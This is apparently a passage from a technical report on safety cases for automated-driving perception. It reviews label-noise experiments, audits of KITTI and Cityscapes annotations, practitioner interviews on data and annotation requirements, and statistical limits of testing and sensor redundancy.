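Researchers measure the effect of errors in training labels by deliberately corrupting a data set's labels and training a detector on them. *Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) did this with the car labels in KITTI. The detector's average precision was 0.629 with the original labels.

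| Damage to the training labels | Probability 25% | Probability 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Missing boxes | 0.593 | 0.518 |
| Shifted and resized boxes | 0.577 | 0.502 |
| Extra boxes | 0.560 | 0.587 |
| Combined | 0.457 | 0.317 |

The detector lost less than a fifth of its score when half of the boxes were missing. In the row for extra boxes, it did better with more of them, which is a reason for some caution. Differences of a few hundredths may come from chance in training.

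Wrong class labels seem to do more harm than other labelling errors. *Annotation quality versus quantity for object detection and instance segmentation* (2024) trained three models on parts of two general image collections, COCO and ADE20K. Wrong classes lowered mean average precision the most, followed by missing labels and then badly placed boxes. Adding poorly labelled images still improved the models, but worse labels brought smaller gains. *Combating noisy labels in object detection datasets* (2022) also found wrong classes the most harmful, followed by spurious boxes and then missing ones. Neither ranking reflects how dangerous an error is, since mistaking a van for a car may lower average precision as much as mistaking a child for a bollard.

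Most of these experiments spread the errors at random, whereas people tend to repeat the same mistake. *Effect of Annotation Errors on Drone Detection with YOLOv3* (2020) compared the two cases by removing 25% of the boxes from videos of drones. When the gaps were random, the detector still learned what a drone looks like, although its confidence dropped. When the gaps persisted over time, some poses of the drone were missing from the labels entirely, and performance fell much further. Annotators who always skip construction workers would probably do similar harm. A figure such as "2% of labels missing" should therefore come with a description of which labels are missing.

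Errors in test labels can change a result without any change to the detector. Justo Miro's team took a published detector, VoxelNeXt, treated the Argoverse 2 test labels as correct, and then moved the boxes at random by distances typical of the errors they had found. VoxelNeXt's average precision fell from 30.5 to 26.0, and its average position error rose from 0.46 to 0.65 metres. The 4.5-point drop in precision is larger than the 2.3 points by which VoxelNeXt had beaten the previous best detector. Label errors can raise or lower a score, and *Noise Aware Evaluation of Object Detectors* (2025) proposes reporting an upper and a lower bound for average precision instead of a single value; the lower bound is the useful one for a safety case.

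### Audits of public driving data

KITTI supplied the test images for the stopped-car calculation, and two recent audits have checked its labels. The first, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), rechecked the pedestrians in 1,497 images, which had 896 original pedestrian labels. Annotators first used two methods to find and mark as many humans as possible. For each box, 11 people then answered whether it contained a real human and 11 answered what that human was doing, with extra answers collected for disputed cases. The probability that the box contained a pedestrian was the share of people who said the human was real multiplied by the share whose answer about the activity fit a pedestrian.

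The audit excluded people less than 25 pixels tall and regions marked "don't care", where KITTI's makers deliberately left objects unlabelled. At a probability threshold of 0.5, it found 228 pedestrians with no label and 156 with a badly fitting box. At a threshold of 0.8, it found 97 and 109. Roughly 10% to 20% of the pedestrians who should have been labelled were not, depending on how sure the annotators had to be.

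Correcting labels cheaply can make them worse. When 11 people answered only the question "Is it a pedestrian?", the 95% confidence interval for each box was 0.41 wide on average, so many borderline boxes could have received either label. This method introduced several hundred new errors. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that poor relabelling adds more errors than it removes.

The second audit, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026), covered all the main classes in KITTI and in Cityscapes, another collection of street scenes, along with two sets of everyday photographs. At least 11 people judged each object. In the table, "clear objects" are at least 40 pixels tall and have a class probability of at least 0.8.

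| Errors in the original labels | KITTI, all objects | KITTI, clear objects | Cityscapes, all objects | Cityscapes, clear objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 22,710 | 961 | 5,249 | 2,229 |
| Badly placed | 7,167 | 2,174 | 2,385 | 1,318 |
| Wrong class | 1,026 | 479 | 85 | 56 |
| Original labels | 39,597 | 39,597 | 62,649 | 62,649 |

The audit's main conclusion, that missing labels are the chief problem in every data set, holds for the full count. Among clear objects in KITTI, however, badly placed boxes outnumber missing ones by more than two to one. Many of the 22,710 missing objects are small or lie in the "don't care" regions. This somewhat supports the stopped-car argument, since a car within 35 metres is large in the image, but the argument would still need its own audit of those cars.

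Experts checked a sample and found that the original KITTI labels missed 41.5% of visible objects, while the new labels still missed 11.6%. The share of labels with the wrong class did not measurably improve.

Changing the reference labels had a large effect on scores. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI, scored a mean average precision of 78.5% against the original labels and 27.3% against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general model that finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. Penquitt and colleagues describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable across the data sets, but on KITTI the best detector under the old labels scored below Grounding DINO under the new ones. Part of the change reflects different rules about what to label, so labelling mistakes don't explain the whole drop. Even so, readers of a safety case can't interpret a score clearly without knowing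 the labelling rules behind it.

### Eighteen types of annotation error

Counting faults in an audit does not show how they arose. Saeeda and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists from six companies and four research institutes and sorted the problems they described into 18 types.

| Group | Types |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Missing attributes; no feedback loop; omissions linked to privacy rules; missing edge cases; selection bias; badly synchronised sensors |
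| Accuracy | Wrong class; faulty boxes; wrong level of detail; insufficient guidance; bias, including too much trust in automatic labels |
| Consistency | Disagreement between annotators; ambiguous instructions; annotators who do not know the purpose; information lost between teams; too little review and logging; no common standards; labels that differ between sensors |

The list helps trace a fault to its cause. One interviewee's project had no label for trams because its classes came from the United States. Another complained of 140-page guidelines, which annotators are unlikely to remember.

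It is less tidy as a classification because it mixes faults in labels with weaknesses in the process. "Insufficient guidance" and "ambiguous instructions" mean nearly the same thing but belong to different groups. It also has no separate type for an ordinary object without a box, the most common fault in the full KITTI count. The researchers dropped problems that came up three times or fewer, which could exclude a rare but deadly one.

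Four industry experts reviewed the list and found it useful. One compared it to the catalogues of failure modes that safety engineers already use, and another suggested rating each type by severity and probability. Such ratings would help a safety case more than a count of how often interviewees mentioned each problem.

### When a model does the labelling

Drawing a box by hand took an average of 44 seconds in the KITTI pedestrian audit, so carmakers have good reason to automate the work. A large model can label recordings in a data centre, where it can take far longer over each frame than a model in a car. It can also combine several sensors and use later frames, in which a half-hidden person steps into view. People then check the boxes instead of drawing them. A fixed model helps consistency by applying the same rule every time, but it can also repeat one mistake across a million images.

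The main danger for testing is that the labelling model and the detector may miss the same pedestrians. Suppose each misses 50 of 1,000 pedestrians, so the test has only 950 labels. If their misses are independent, the detector misses about 48 of the labelled pedestrians, and the measured miss rate of 5% is correct. If both miss the same 50 people, the detector finds every labelled pedestrian, and the measured miss rate is zero.

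Detectors tend to overlook the same people that annotators overlooked. In the pedestrian audit, Penquitt and colleagues used two detectors to search for 330 known label errors, which were missing or badly placed boxes. One detector found 260 and the other found 186. With looser rules on size, up to 66% of the errors were missed. The researchers attribute the misses mainly to the detectors, since the search cannot flag a person if the detector proposes no box for them.

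Software for finding label errors has similar trouble. In the larger audit, Penquitt and colleagues got the best results by ranking Grounding DINO's unmatched detections by confidence. At its best setting on Cityscapes, this method found 44% of the errors, and 72% of its warnings were false alarms. In *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026) instead used pretrained models to turn labelled objects into lists of numbers, then compared the lists. This method reliably found wrong classes in KITTI and in a set of everyday photographs, but had difficulty with misplaced boxes.

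Human review is only a partial safeguard, because suggested labels influence reviewers. In the larger audit, showing annotators a proposed class raised that class's share of their answers by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects and 6.1 points for Cityscapes, but did not raise it for KITTI. One of Saeeda's interviewees described annotators who approved a tool's labels without checking them. Reviewers who check proposed boxes one by one are also never asked about a pedestrian that has no box.

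Automatic labels are easier to defend for training than for testing, because a sound test can expose the harm they cause in training. For reference labels, human annotators should label a random sample of images without seeing any model's output. The team can then compare the detector's miss rate for pedestrians the labelling model found with its miss rate for those only the annotators found. In the earlier example with 20 unlabelled pedestrians, these rates were 1% and 75%, a clear sign that the detector and the labelling model tend to miss the same pedestrians. It also helps if the labelling model uses a sensor that the detector lacks, such as lidar, which may detect a person in dark clothes at night who barely shows in the camera image.

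### An annotation specification that can serve as evidence

An assessor cannot tell from the finished labels alone which rules the annotators followed. The safety case therefore needs a written specification of those rules and records showing that the annotators applied them. For a pedestrian detector, the specification might contain the following.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Reference labels for a limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres |
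| What to label | Every person at least 25 pixels tall, including construction workers and wheelchair users |
| Hidden people | One box for the visible part and a second for the estimated whole body |
| Doubtful cases | Label as "unclear"; testers report results with and without these cases |
| Precision | Box edges within 3 pixels; three-dimensional positions at the camera's time stamp |
| Quality limits | 95% confidence that less than 1% of people lack a label; separate agreement figures for hard cases |
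| Process | Number and training of annotators; tools and models; whether annotators saw suggestions |
| Traceability | Each label linked to a version of the rules, a tool version and a review |
| Use of the audit | A method for adding unlabelled people to the miss rate |

Each number needs a justification based on the vehicle's requirements. For example, the 25-pixel minimum is acceptable only if a small child's image still exceeds it at the greatest distance in the requirement. The limit on unlabelled people determines the size of the audit. As with the stop signs, 300 independent cases with no omissions would just about support a claim that less than 1% of people are unlabelled.

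The version number matters because labelling rules change during a project. In *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), by Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, practitioners described unsettled questions such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Suppose version 3 adds construction workers to the pedestrian class, but the test set still includes images labelled under version 2. Correct detections of workers in the older images would count as false positives, and a detector that ignores workers would score better on those images than it should. If every label has a version number, the team can find the older images and relabel them.

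The team also has to set the rule for doubtful cases before it tests the detector. Otherwise the team could look at each missed pedestrian afterwards and decide that the image was unclear.

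## What practitioners report about linking model quality to data and annotation

A safety case should trace the vehicle's hazards without gaps down to the annotation rules, such as how to draw a box around a partly hidden cyclist. Researchers in Gothenburg have repeatedly asked engineers how well this works in practice. The engineers could often turn requirements on the car into requirements on perception accuracy, but had much more trouble turning those into requirements on data and labels.

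The most detailed accounts come from Precog, a Swedish study that led to two papers in 2023. One, by Heyn and colleagues, covers data, annotation and relations between companies. The other, by Habibullah and colleagues, covers requirements.

### Nineteen people and one diagram

The researchers held seven interview sessions on Microsoft Teams between December 2021 and April 2022, each lasting 90 minutes to two hours. The 19 participants came from three international carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. The researchers planned the sessions as group interviews because no single person knows enough about perception, data science, requirements and safety. But two sessions had only one participant each, and one of these participants was the only safety engineer in the study.

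The researchers showed participants a diagram that runs from data and annotation, through the learned model, to the vehicle function. They asked how a requirement on the function, such as braking for pedestrians, relates to requirements on the data and labels. Each step in the diagram corresponds to a claim in a safety case, for example that labels of a certain quality are good enough for a certain miss rate. The researchers also asked how a learned model can become part of a safety case and in what context that case is valid.

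Interviews like these record what experienced people find difficult, but they cannot measure how much each difficulty harms a detector, and they miss problems that nobody has noticed. The researchers recruited through an open call, their own contacts and participants' suggestions, so the sample is not random. Few new topics came up after the fifth session, which suggests the researchers had found the main concerns at these five companies. Heyn and colleagues consider Swedish carmakers representative because several belong to international groups such as Geely and Volkswagen, but companies with the same owner can work very differently.

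### Where the numbers run out

Seventeen of the 19 participants discussed how to break down requirements, more than discussed any other topic that Habibullah and colleagues counted. One said that the team usually starts by setting a limit on collisions, sketching the functions the car needs, and dividing the limit among them, then repeats the process for smaller and smaller parts.

Another participant could translate a function requirement into a rough figure for perception accuracy, but not that figure into a requirement for label precision. The developers have to do that themselves, because the precision needed depends on how the software works. With so many translations, the participant said, "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere".

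The car's position requirement does not determine how precise the labels must be. Suppose the vehicle team needs positions to be correct within 50 centimetres, and the labels have random errors with a standard deviation of 40 centimetres. These errors largely cancel out in training because the model learns from thousands of boxes. But if every label were 40 centimetres too far to the left, the model would learn the same error.

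Even random label errors distort test results. If the detector's errors have a standard deviation of 30 centimetres and the label errors are independent of them with a standard deviation of 40 centimetres, the measured standard deviation is √(30² + 40²) = 50 centimetres. The same function requirement can therefore allow imprecise labels in the training data but call for precise ones in the test data. The Bosch and York study of pedestrian crossings paired a 50-centimetre position limit with a rule that boxes be at most 10% too large. A carmaker would still have to show that this rule is strict enough for its own detector.

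Participants disagreed about how much of the traditional method still applies. One thought it impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour by breaking requirements down step by step. Another would keep the traditional method for everything except the driving software, for which their team relies on scenarios and a few high-level measures of safety and comfort. The second view seems more reasonable. The stopped-car calculation did connect a crash rate to a miss rate, although some of its assumptions were doubtful, so breaking requirements down shouldn't be ruled out from the start.

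### Small changes with large effects

A participant who works on image quality can set measurable requirements on sharpness, but said that their effect on a learned model is "not at all linear". Another had seen the same problem with sensors, calibration and annotation, where a small error can make the whole system fail instead of getting slightly worse.

Thresholds are one likely reason. Suppose the software ignores detections with a confidence below 0.50, and a distant pedestrian scores 0.55. A slightly blurred lens lowers the score to 0.51, and the car behaves as before. A little more blur lowers it to 0.49, and the pedestrian disappears from the output. If this continues for nine frames, a tracker like the one in the stopped-car example also drops the pedestrian.

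If a slightly blurred lens performs as well as a sharp one, a team cannot assume that more blur will also be harmless. To justify a limit on blur, it has to measure the miss rate at several levels of blur and set the limit some margin below the level where the rate starts to climb. Limits on label errors need the same kind of testing, but the team has to train another model for each measurement.

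According to Heyn and colleagues, all interviewees agreed that the cost of annotation rises linearly with the number of images but exponentially with the quality of the labels. If each step up in quality doubles the price per image, three steps cost as much as labelling eight times as many images at the original quality. One participant from the annotation company pointed out that adding more images also brings diminishing returns. Without measurements, a team with a fixed budget can only guess whether more images or better labels would improve its detector more.

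### Writing the data specification last

Participants described developing models in a loop, whereas a customer can write a specification for ordinary software before development starts. They record data, annotate some of it, train a model and look at its accuracy for each class. If the model is poor at recognising buses, for example, the team that selects data looks for more buses. Some teams also use the model's uncertainty estimates to decide what to collect.

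Even the format of the resulting specification varies. One company uses text documents to specify the amount and distribution of data it needs. Another participant's team specifies many object classes early because it cannot predict which ones it will need. This is sensible, since a team can merge "construction worker" and "pedestrian" later without relabelling the images, which it would have to do to split a combined class. But the extra classes make annotation harder because each one adds borderline cases.

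Searching for rare examples takes time as well. One participant mentioned animals, which a team has to find in its recordings before sending the images to annotators. A requirement for 500 images of animals on the road may be easy to write, but nobody knows in advance how many hours of driving will be needed to meet it.

This kind of loop is awkward for a safety case because a specification that only describes the collected data cannot show what is missing from it. Heyn and colleagues still regard the final data specification as a key input to the safety case. That seems right if the team has recorded why it added each batch and then tests the model on data that was not used in the loop.

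### Requirements without a unit

Participants had no agreed measure of variety. One asked how to divide all the possible scenes with children, whether by the size of the bounding box or by the surroundings. The coverage measures described earlier can count the combinations once somebody has chosen the categories, but this participant found that choice difficult.

Participants also had trouble measuring annotation quality. One did not know how to check whether annotators had reached the quality level a customer had specified. A supplier said carmakers were pressing for better-defined quality measures, which it found hard to provide. Without such measures, a contract can easily specify the number of images and the price but leave quality to the annotators. Heyn and colleagues give a 20-second limit per image as an example of how the annotation process itself can lower quality.

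*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports similar complaints from outside the car industry. The ten interviewees included two academics, and the companies in the study also worked on telecommunications, industrial cameras and small connected devices. Six of the ten said they lacked requirements on data variety or criteria for completeness. One had a requirement to collect data "under varying weather conditions" and asked what that meant. Another had a requirement that images contain a road, but it didn't specify what kind. Teams often selected data according to unwritten habits.

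The same vagueness makes it hard to specify a run-time monitor, which watches the model in operation. If a data requirement gives a minimum brightness for the images, a monitor can check the same limit and raise an alarm when the scene is too dark, but a requirement for "varying weather" gives it no limit to check. Five of the ten interviewees had difficulty defining suitable measures for monitors, and some didn't know what a confidence score meant for the correctness of an output. Five also found that the safety standards they used gave too little guidance. One pointed out that ISO 26262 covers failure rates for hardware but takes a purely process-based approach to software.

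### Following a fault back to a label

Seven Precog participants raised traceability, the ability to follow a requirement or a fault from one stage of development to another. One of them said it is hard to find the responsible module when a vehicle function misses its target. Every module may even work as intended while their combination causes strange behaviour.

Suppose a car brakes late for a cyclist. The detector found her in every frame, but its boxes kept changing size. The tracker estimated a growing distance from the shrinking boxes, so the planner treated her as riding away. All three modules could pass their own tests. The cause might be that some annotators included the bicycle in the box and others labelled only the rider, so the detector learned to do both.

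To find this cause, an engineer needs links from the recorded drive to the model version, from that version to its training images, and from each image to the rules in force when it was labelled. Traditional traceability connects requirements, code and tests, and participants wanted it to cover data sets, models and driving scenarios as well. One participant wanted to be able to show the public, if necessary, exactly which data had been used to train a model.

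Such links can show which images and rules contributed to a model, but not which of them caused a particular error. They are mainly useful for deciding where to start investigating. In the cyclist example, the team would have to correct the labels, retrain the detector and repeat the test to be reasonably sure that the labels caused the error.

### Promises that nobody can keep

A supplier's engineer said that customers typically ask for a function that never misses a pedestrian. No detector achieves this, and testing can't confirm it. The engineer breaks the demand down until each component has a feasible requirement. This is sensible, but it weakens the claim, so the carmaker has to drop "never" from its safety case and show that the rest of the car can compensate for the misses.

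One participant described a different mistake, in which annotation customers set a clear precision requirement but send data that make it impossible to meet. For example, a client might ask for three-dimensional boxes that are correct within 5 centimetres, although a distant car appears in the lidar scan as only three points. Even a careful annotator cannot recover the position of a bumper that the laser never hit. Annotating a trial batch before signing the contract would probably reveal most of these cases.

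Participants were also unsure what a good target would be. One asked whether finding 99% of the objects is enough, and whether a recall of 100% would be acceptable with a precision of 50%. None of them disclosed their companies' targets because of confidentiality, so outsiders cannot judge how well the companies have answered these questions.

### Five votes for consistency

In April 2022 the researchers presented their findings at a two-and-a-half-hour workshop in Gothenburg and let the participants vote on the topics. Participants could vote for several topics in each theme, but only once for each topic. Heyn and colleagues give the results as percentages, which are easy to convert to vote counts.

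| Theme | Votes | Most votes | Next | Fewest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 46 | Data selection: 6 | Data variation: 5 | Storage, maintainability: 0 |
| Annotation | 31 | Consistency: 5 | Correctness, general quality, ground truth: 4 each | Pixel precision: 0 |
| Companies and contracts | 46 | Tools: 10 | Transparency: 9 | Crowd-sourcing: 1 |

Heyn and colleagues conclude that consistent annotation was the most pressing challenge, but the participants' vote only weakly supports this. Consistency received 16% of 31 votes, and correctness would have come first if one person had chosen it instead of consistency. Participants also voted for the topics most important or relevant to them, which may not be the most difficult ones.

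The topics "annotation precision" and "pixel precision" received one vote between them, compared with five for consistency. In the interviews, engineers from one team also said precision was easier to solve than consistency. One of them explained that hundreds of annotators had interpreted the same specification differently, so they gave one type of object different classes in different images.

It is unclear how independent the vote was of the interviews. Heyn and colleagues count 25 workshop participants, five of whom had been interviewed. Habibullah and colleagues describe the same workshop as having roughly 20 participants, many of them interviewees. If the second account is right, the vote partly repeated the interviews.

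### What they said about the safety case itself

Precog participants expected the safety case to consist of modules, some of them for learned components. They regarded data requirements and the management of training and validation data as part of the evidence. One warned that the argument has to match what developers really do. If teams select data by habit, the safety case may describe a selection process they don't follow.

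One participant said that nobody had yet established a method for building such a case because the relevant standards were still in preparation. That was a fair description in early 2022, almost three years before ISO/PAS 8800 came out. Another complaint, which may last longer, was that engineers who are not safety specialists find it hard to understand what a standard means for their daily work. These engineers are often the people who choose the data and train the model.

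Practitioners disagreed about simulated data. One team runs millions of scenarios in simulation because some are too dangerous for a test driver. One participant did not consider synthetic camera or lidar data realistic enough for validation, and thought that proving otherwise could take more real data than the simulation saves. Both may be right, since a simulator may be good enough to find faults but not to estimate a miss rate.

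One carmaker's team incorporates its suppliers' safety arguments into the vehicle's safety case and reviews the details with them. But the company sometimes has to rely on trust. A participant had repeatedly asked for a study showing that satellite positioning or map data met a required level of safety, and had never received one. A safety case would then include an unsupported assumption about that data, and the carmaker would need either other evidence or a design that tolerates wrong positions.

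### The same complaints in 2025

Three years after Precog, Saeeda and colleagues asked more specifically about the rules for labelling. Their November 2025 paper, *RE for AI in Practice*, reports 19 interviews between September 2024 and February 2025 with people from six companies and four research organisations. Only one of the companies was a carmaker. The researchers grouped the problems into five challenges.

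| Challenge | Reported causes | Reported consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps for rare or ambiguous cases | Too little real data; annotators with little training | Failures in rare situations; relabelling |
| Ambiguous rules | Complex guidelines; images that are themselves unclear | Biased labels; agreement that is hard to measure |
| Changing rules | New cases, laws and customer wishes | Outdated instructions; batches sent back for correction |
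| Inconsistent rules | Improvised definitions; poor communication between teams and vendors | Large differences between annotators |
| Lack of resources | Low pay, tight deadlines, unsuitable tools | Difficult cases skipped; fewer quality checks |

Some interviewees gave figures. One reported that manual checks had fallen from 10% to 5% of labels. Another said that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as proper labelling would have. A third said the team had lost 15% of its 3D annotations to conflicts between software versions. These are individual recollections, so they show that such losses happen but not how common they are.

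Much had stayed the same since Precog. Teams still developed their rules while they collected the data, and one interviewee called the process mostly improvised. Annotators still disagreed about difficult scenes. Some interviewees also described annotators who did not understand why they were labelling something, which makes it hard to decide cases the rules do not settle.

In 2023, Heyn and colleagues wrote that companies did not yet seem to use the published methods for checking agreement between annotators. Interviewees in the later study by Saeeda and colleagues did use them, including Cohen's kappa, but found the results hard to interpret for ambiguous cases. Saeeda and colleagues also describe version-controlled guidelines as current practice, but one of their interviewees could not trace problems to specific versions of the annotations. Either companies differ a lot, or daily practice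 falls short of the official process.

Gaps for rare cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. Saeeda and colleagues give them the highest priority and rate inconsistent instructions as a moderate problem. The earlier Precog vote appears to reverse this order, but workshop participants voted on inconsistent labels rather than inconsistent instructions. They also named rare cases as a cause of inconsistent labels. The results therefore give no good reason to think that consistency has become less important.

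In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied the problems that changing requirements cause beyond annotation. They interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. They use "requirements debt" to mean the problems that arise later when a team leaves requirements incomplete, inconsistent or out of date.

In their account, a link that was once sound can break. For example, a team may retrain its model to predict where pedestrians will walk, while the written requirements still cover only where they are now. Nobody has set a limit on wrong predictions, so no test checks for them. Or a company may install a new lidar with a different range and update the detector's requirements, but forget those for the software that combines lidar and camera data. Regional differences add more versions. One interviewee said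 that crash-avoidance tests, once the same across Europe, were now being adapted for individual countries.

Saeeda and Abraham distinguish many kinds of debt, such as "timing debt" and "compliance debt", but measure none of them. They had also planned to ask about evolving requirements, so it is not surprising that interviewees talked about them. The specific ways the links broke are more useful to a safety team than the general finding that requirements change.

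These studies all came from the same research community in Gothenburg and some share authors, so they are less independent than they may appear. Employees of the software company Zenseact and the annotation company Kognic co-wrote both Precog papers, and Saeeda and Abraham also interviewed people from both companies. The complaints have clearly persisted in this part of the industry, but there is less evidence about carmakers in places such as China or the United States.

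### Evidence that belongs to someone else

Carmakers traditionally buy parts by writing a specification, sending it to several suppliers and choosing the cheapest suitable offer. This works for a part that a drawing can define but badly for a detector, because the carmaker and supplier discover much of the specification during development. If the first tests show that the training data need more cyclists at night, the two may have to renegotiate a fixed contract to settle who pays for the extra data.

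One carmaker's team told the Precog researchers that it had avoided choosing a supplier on price or accuracy alone, because it wanted a partner with whom it could adapt the work without immediately discussing money. Heyn and colleagues recommend such partnerships in general. These partnerships make changes easier but make it less clear who is responsible for the result, so even a looser contract has to specify who approves each change to the data and the labelling rules.

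The carmaker also needs evidence that other companies hold, while those companies need information from the carmaker.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | Who needs it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and required distances | Carmaker | Supplier, to set the limits on the model's errors |
| Records of how the team selected the data | Supplier | Carmaker, to show that the data fit the ODD |
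| Model versions and known failures | Supplier | Carmaker, to design the rest of the car around them |
| Labelling rules, their versions and agreement figures | Annotation company | Supplier and carmaker, to judge the test results |

Suppliers have reason to keep some of this private, because their data and tools are part of what they sell. One Precog participant said that carmakers normally see such details only at joint reviews on the supplier's premises. Proprietary tools also make checking harder, since a carmaker that cannot open the supplier's annotation files cannot check the labels. This may be why tools and transparency received 19 of the 46 votes in their theme. One company found no suitable product on the market and combined its own tools with open-source software.

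One participant said that a carmaker has to prove its own diligence, especially if a case goes to court, so it needs to know which data its supplier used. Further down the supply chain, the buyer of annotations similarly depends on the annotation company to explain how it guarantees annotation quality.

Learned models are usually called black boxes partly because of these business relationships. In Heyn and colleagues' study of training data and monitors, one interviewee said the model was a black box because the supplier would not reveal the details. The researchers recommend that companies avoid overly restrictive protection of intellectual property. But the same interviewee also called neural networks black boxes in themselves, and even an engineer with full access to the model's parameters could not tell from them why it missed a particular pedestrian.

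For a safety case, access to the data records, labelling rules and test failures would probably be more useful than access to the network. It may also be easier to negotiate, because a supplier can let an independent assessor inspect the records without giving the carmaker a copy. The contract should list these records as deliverables from the start, because a supplier that did not keep them during development can't easily reconstruct them later.

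### Advice that still needs a trial

The interview studies contain a lot of advice but no report of a project that followed it and measured the result. Some of the advice has indirect support.

| Advice | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Put consistent labels before pixel precision | Interviews and a small vote; experiments in which wrong classes did more harm than badly placed boxes |
| Check whether better labels help more than additional ones | Opinions on both sides; the answer probably depends on the starting quality |
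| Link every label to a version of the rules | Reports of faults that teams could not trace without such links |
| Use open-source tools in joint projects | Reports from companies that already use some |
| Form partnerships instead of buying from a fixed specification | One carmaker's account of its own choice |

Saeeda, Rohacova and colleagues suggest that carmakers and suppliers adopt a shared language for requirements and a reference architecture (a common plan of the system's parts). A shared language could prevent two companies from using "annotation quality" in different senses, though it is still uncertain whether one is feasible. Saeeda and colleagues' list of 18 annotation errors is a smaller step toward shared terms. Practitioners thought the list would help with supplier reviews and with introducing new staff to a project.

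In November 2023, six people from a related research project rated the conclusions of the study on training data and monitors. Four agreed that better requirements work could help balance suppliers' secrecy against the needs of a safety argument, one was neutral and one disagreed. The raters did not have to try the idea, and expert approval like this is useful for finding bad ideas but does not show that a good one works.

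Some recommendations also conflict. Saeeda and colleagues report advice both to simplify the labelling guidelines and to cover more rare cases. One of their interviewees called it contradictory to want guidelines that are both concise and complete. A possible compromise is a short set of rules with a searchable collection of past labelling decisions, similar to the examples and tooltips that other interviewees recommended.

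A company could test this compromise by giving two groups of annotators the same difficult images, one group with the long guidelines and the other with the short rules and the collection of cases, and comparing both sets of labels with those of experts. If annotators using the long guidelines overlooked 4% of pedestrians, the company would need about 1,140 pedestrians per group to detect a reduction to 2%, at 5% significance and 80% power and assuming independent omissions. Drawing the boxes would take each group about 14 hours at the 44 seconds per box measured in the KITTI audit.

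## How far tests, redundancy and run-time monitors support the claim

A detector that finds every pedestrian in a well-labelled test set may still miss the next one on the road. The safety case therefore needs an upper limit on the miss rate, and the size of the test set determines how low that limit can be.

### Zero misses in 30,000 pedestrians

Suppose a detector misses each pedestrian with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it misses none of *n* pedestrians is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

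*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. A team that sees no failures in *n* independent trials can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also explains the 300 stop signs that the team needed for each combination of conditions.

To support a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 independent pedestrians without a miss. The practitioner's target of one collision in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a collision. One car driving day and night would take about 340,000 years to do this, and 10,000 cars would take 34 years.

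A detector also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. If its true miss rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of detecting all 30,000 pedestrians. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is 74%. A team could allow one miss, but it would then need about 47,000 pedestrians to support the same claim. It must choose the rule before the test, since a team that keeps adding pedestrians until the detector passes will accept too many bad detectors.

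Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, applied the same reasoning to deaths on German roads. In 2019 there were four deaths per billion kilometres, or one every 250 million. An automated car would have to drive 750 million kilometres without a death to show that it is no worse. Gottschalk and colleagues want it to be at least ten times safer, with perception causing at most half of the remaining deaths, which raises the distance to 15 billion kilometres. With one image every ten metres, people would have to label 1.5 trillion images at a cost of €1.16 trillion, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

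This is their most favourable case, though they admit that several of the multipliers are guesses. The labelling cost applies only if the team tests the detector on recordings. Counting deaths on the road needs no labels, but it exposes people to the danger the team is trying to measure.

Tests can therefore support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on missed pedestrians, but they can hardly support a limit of one crash in a billion hours. A team can calculate the crash limit from the miss limit, as in the stopped-car example, but the result depends on assumptions, such as that misses are independent from frame to frame.

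### A thousand frames of ten people

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 frames, 100 for each of ten pedestrians, and the detector misses nobody. If the frames were independent trials, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 0.3%.

But the team has seen only ten people. If the detector consistently missed a fifth of all pedestrians, perhaps because of dark clothing, there would still be an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of the ten was among them. With 95% confidence, the team can claim only that the detector consistently misses less than 26% of people, since 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26. The extra frames do provide evidence that detections of these ten people don't flicker.

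Often the truth lies between ten trials and 1,000. If each person appears in *m* frames and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person, *n* frames are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent trials. With ρ = 0.1, the 1,000 frames count as 92 trials. With ρ = 0.5, they count as 20.

Gottschalk and colleagues assume that little correlation remains after a car has driven ten metres. That may be reasonable for the scenery, but a pedestrian seen from 50, 40 and 30 metres is the same person in the same clothes. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) also points out that several scenes in the nuScenes data set come from the same drive, so there may be fewer independent trials than scenes. A safety case should therefore report the number of people, drives and places as well as the number of frames. The team can estimate the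 uncertainty in the miss rate by repeatedly recalculating it with whole drives left out.

### Two channels and a shared cause

Redundancy seems to offer a way around these numbers. Suppose a car has two channels, a camera and a lidar, each with its own detector, and brakes if either detects a pedestrian. If each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian in 1 case in 1,000,000 (0.001²).

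Testing the one-in-a-million claim directly requires three million pedestrians. If the channels are independent, about 3,700 pedestrians per channel are enough, including a small increase because both results have to hold.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a shared cause, such as a parked van that hides the person from both sensors. The shared cause alone makes both channels fail with probability 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the rate for independent channels, and the coincidental misses add less than one in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues express the same effect in terms of the correlation ρ between the two channels' failures:

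joint miss rate ≈ ρ*p* + *p*².

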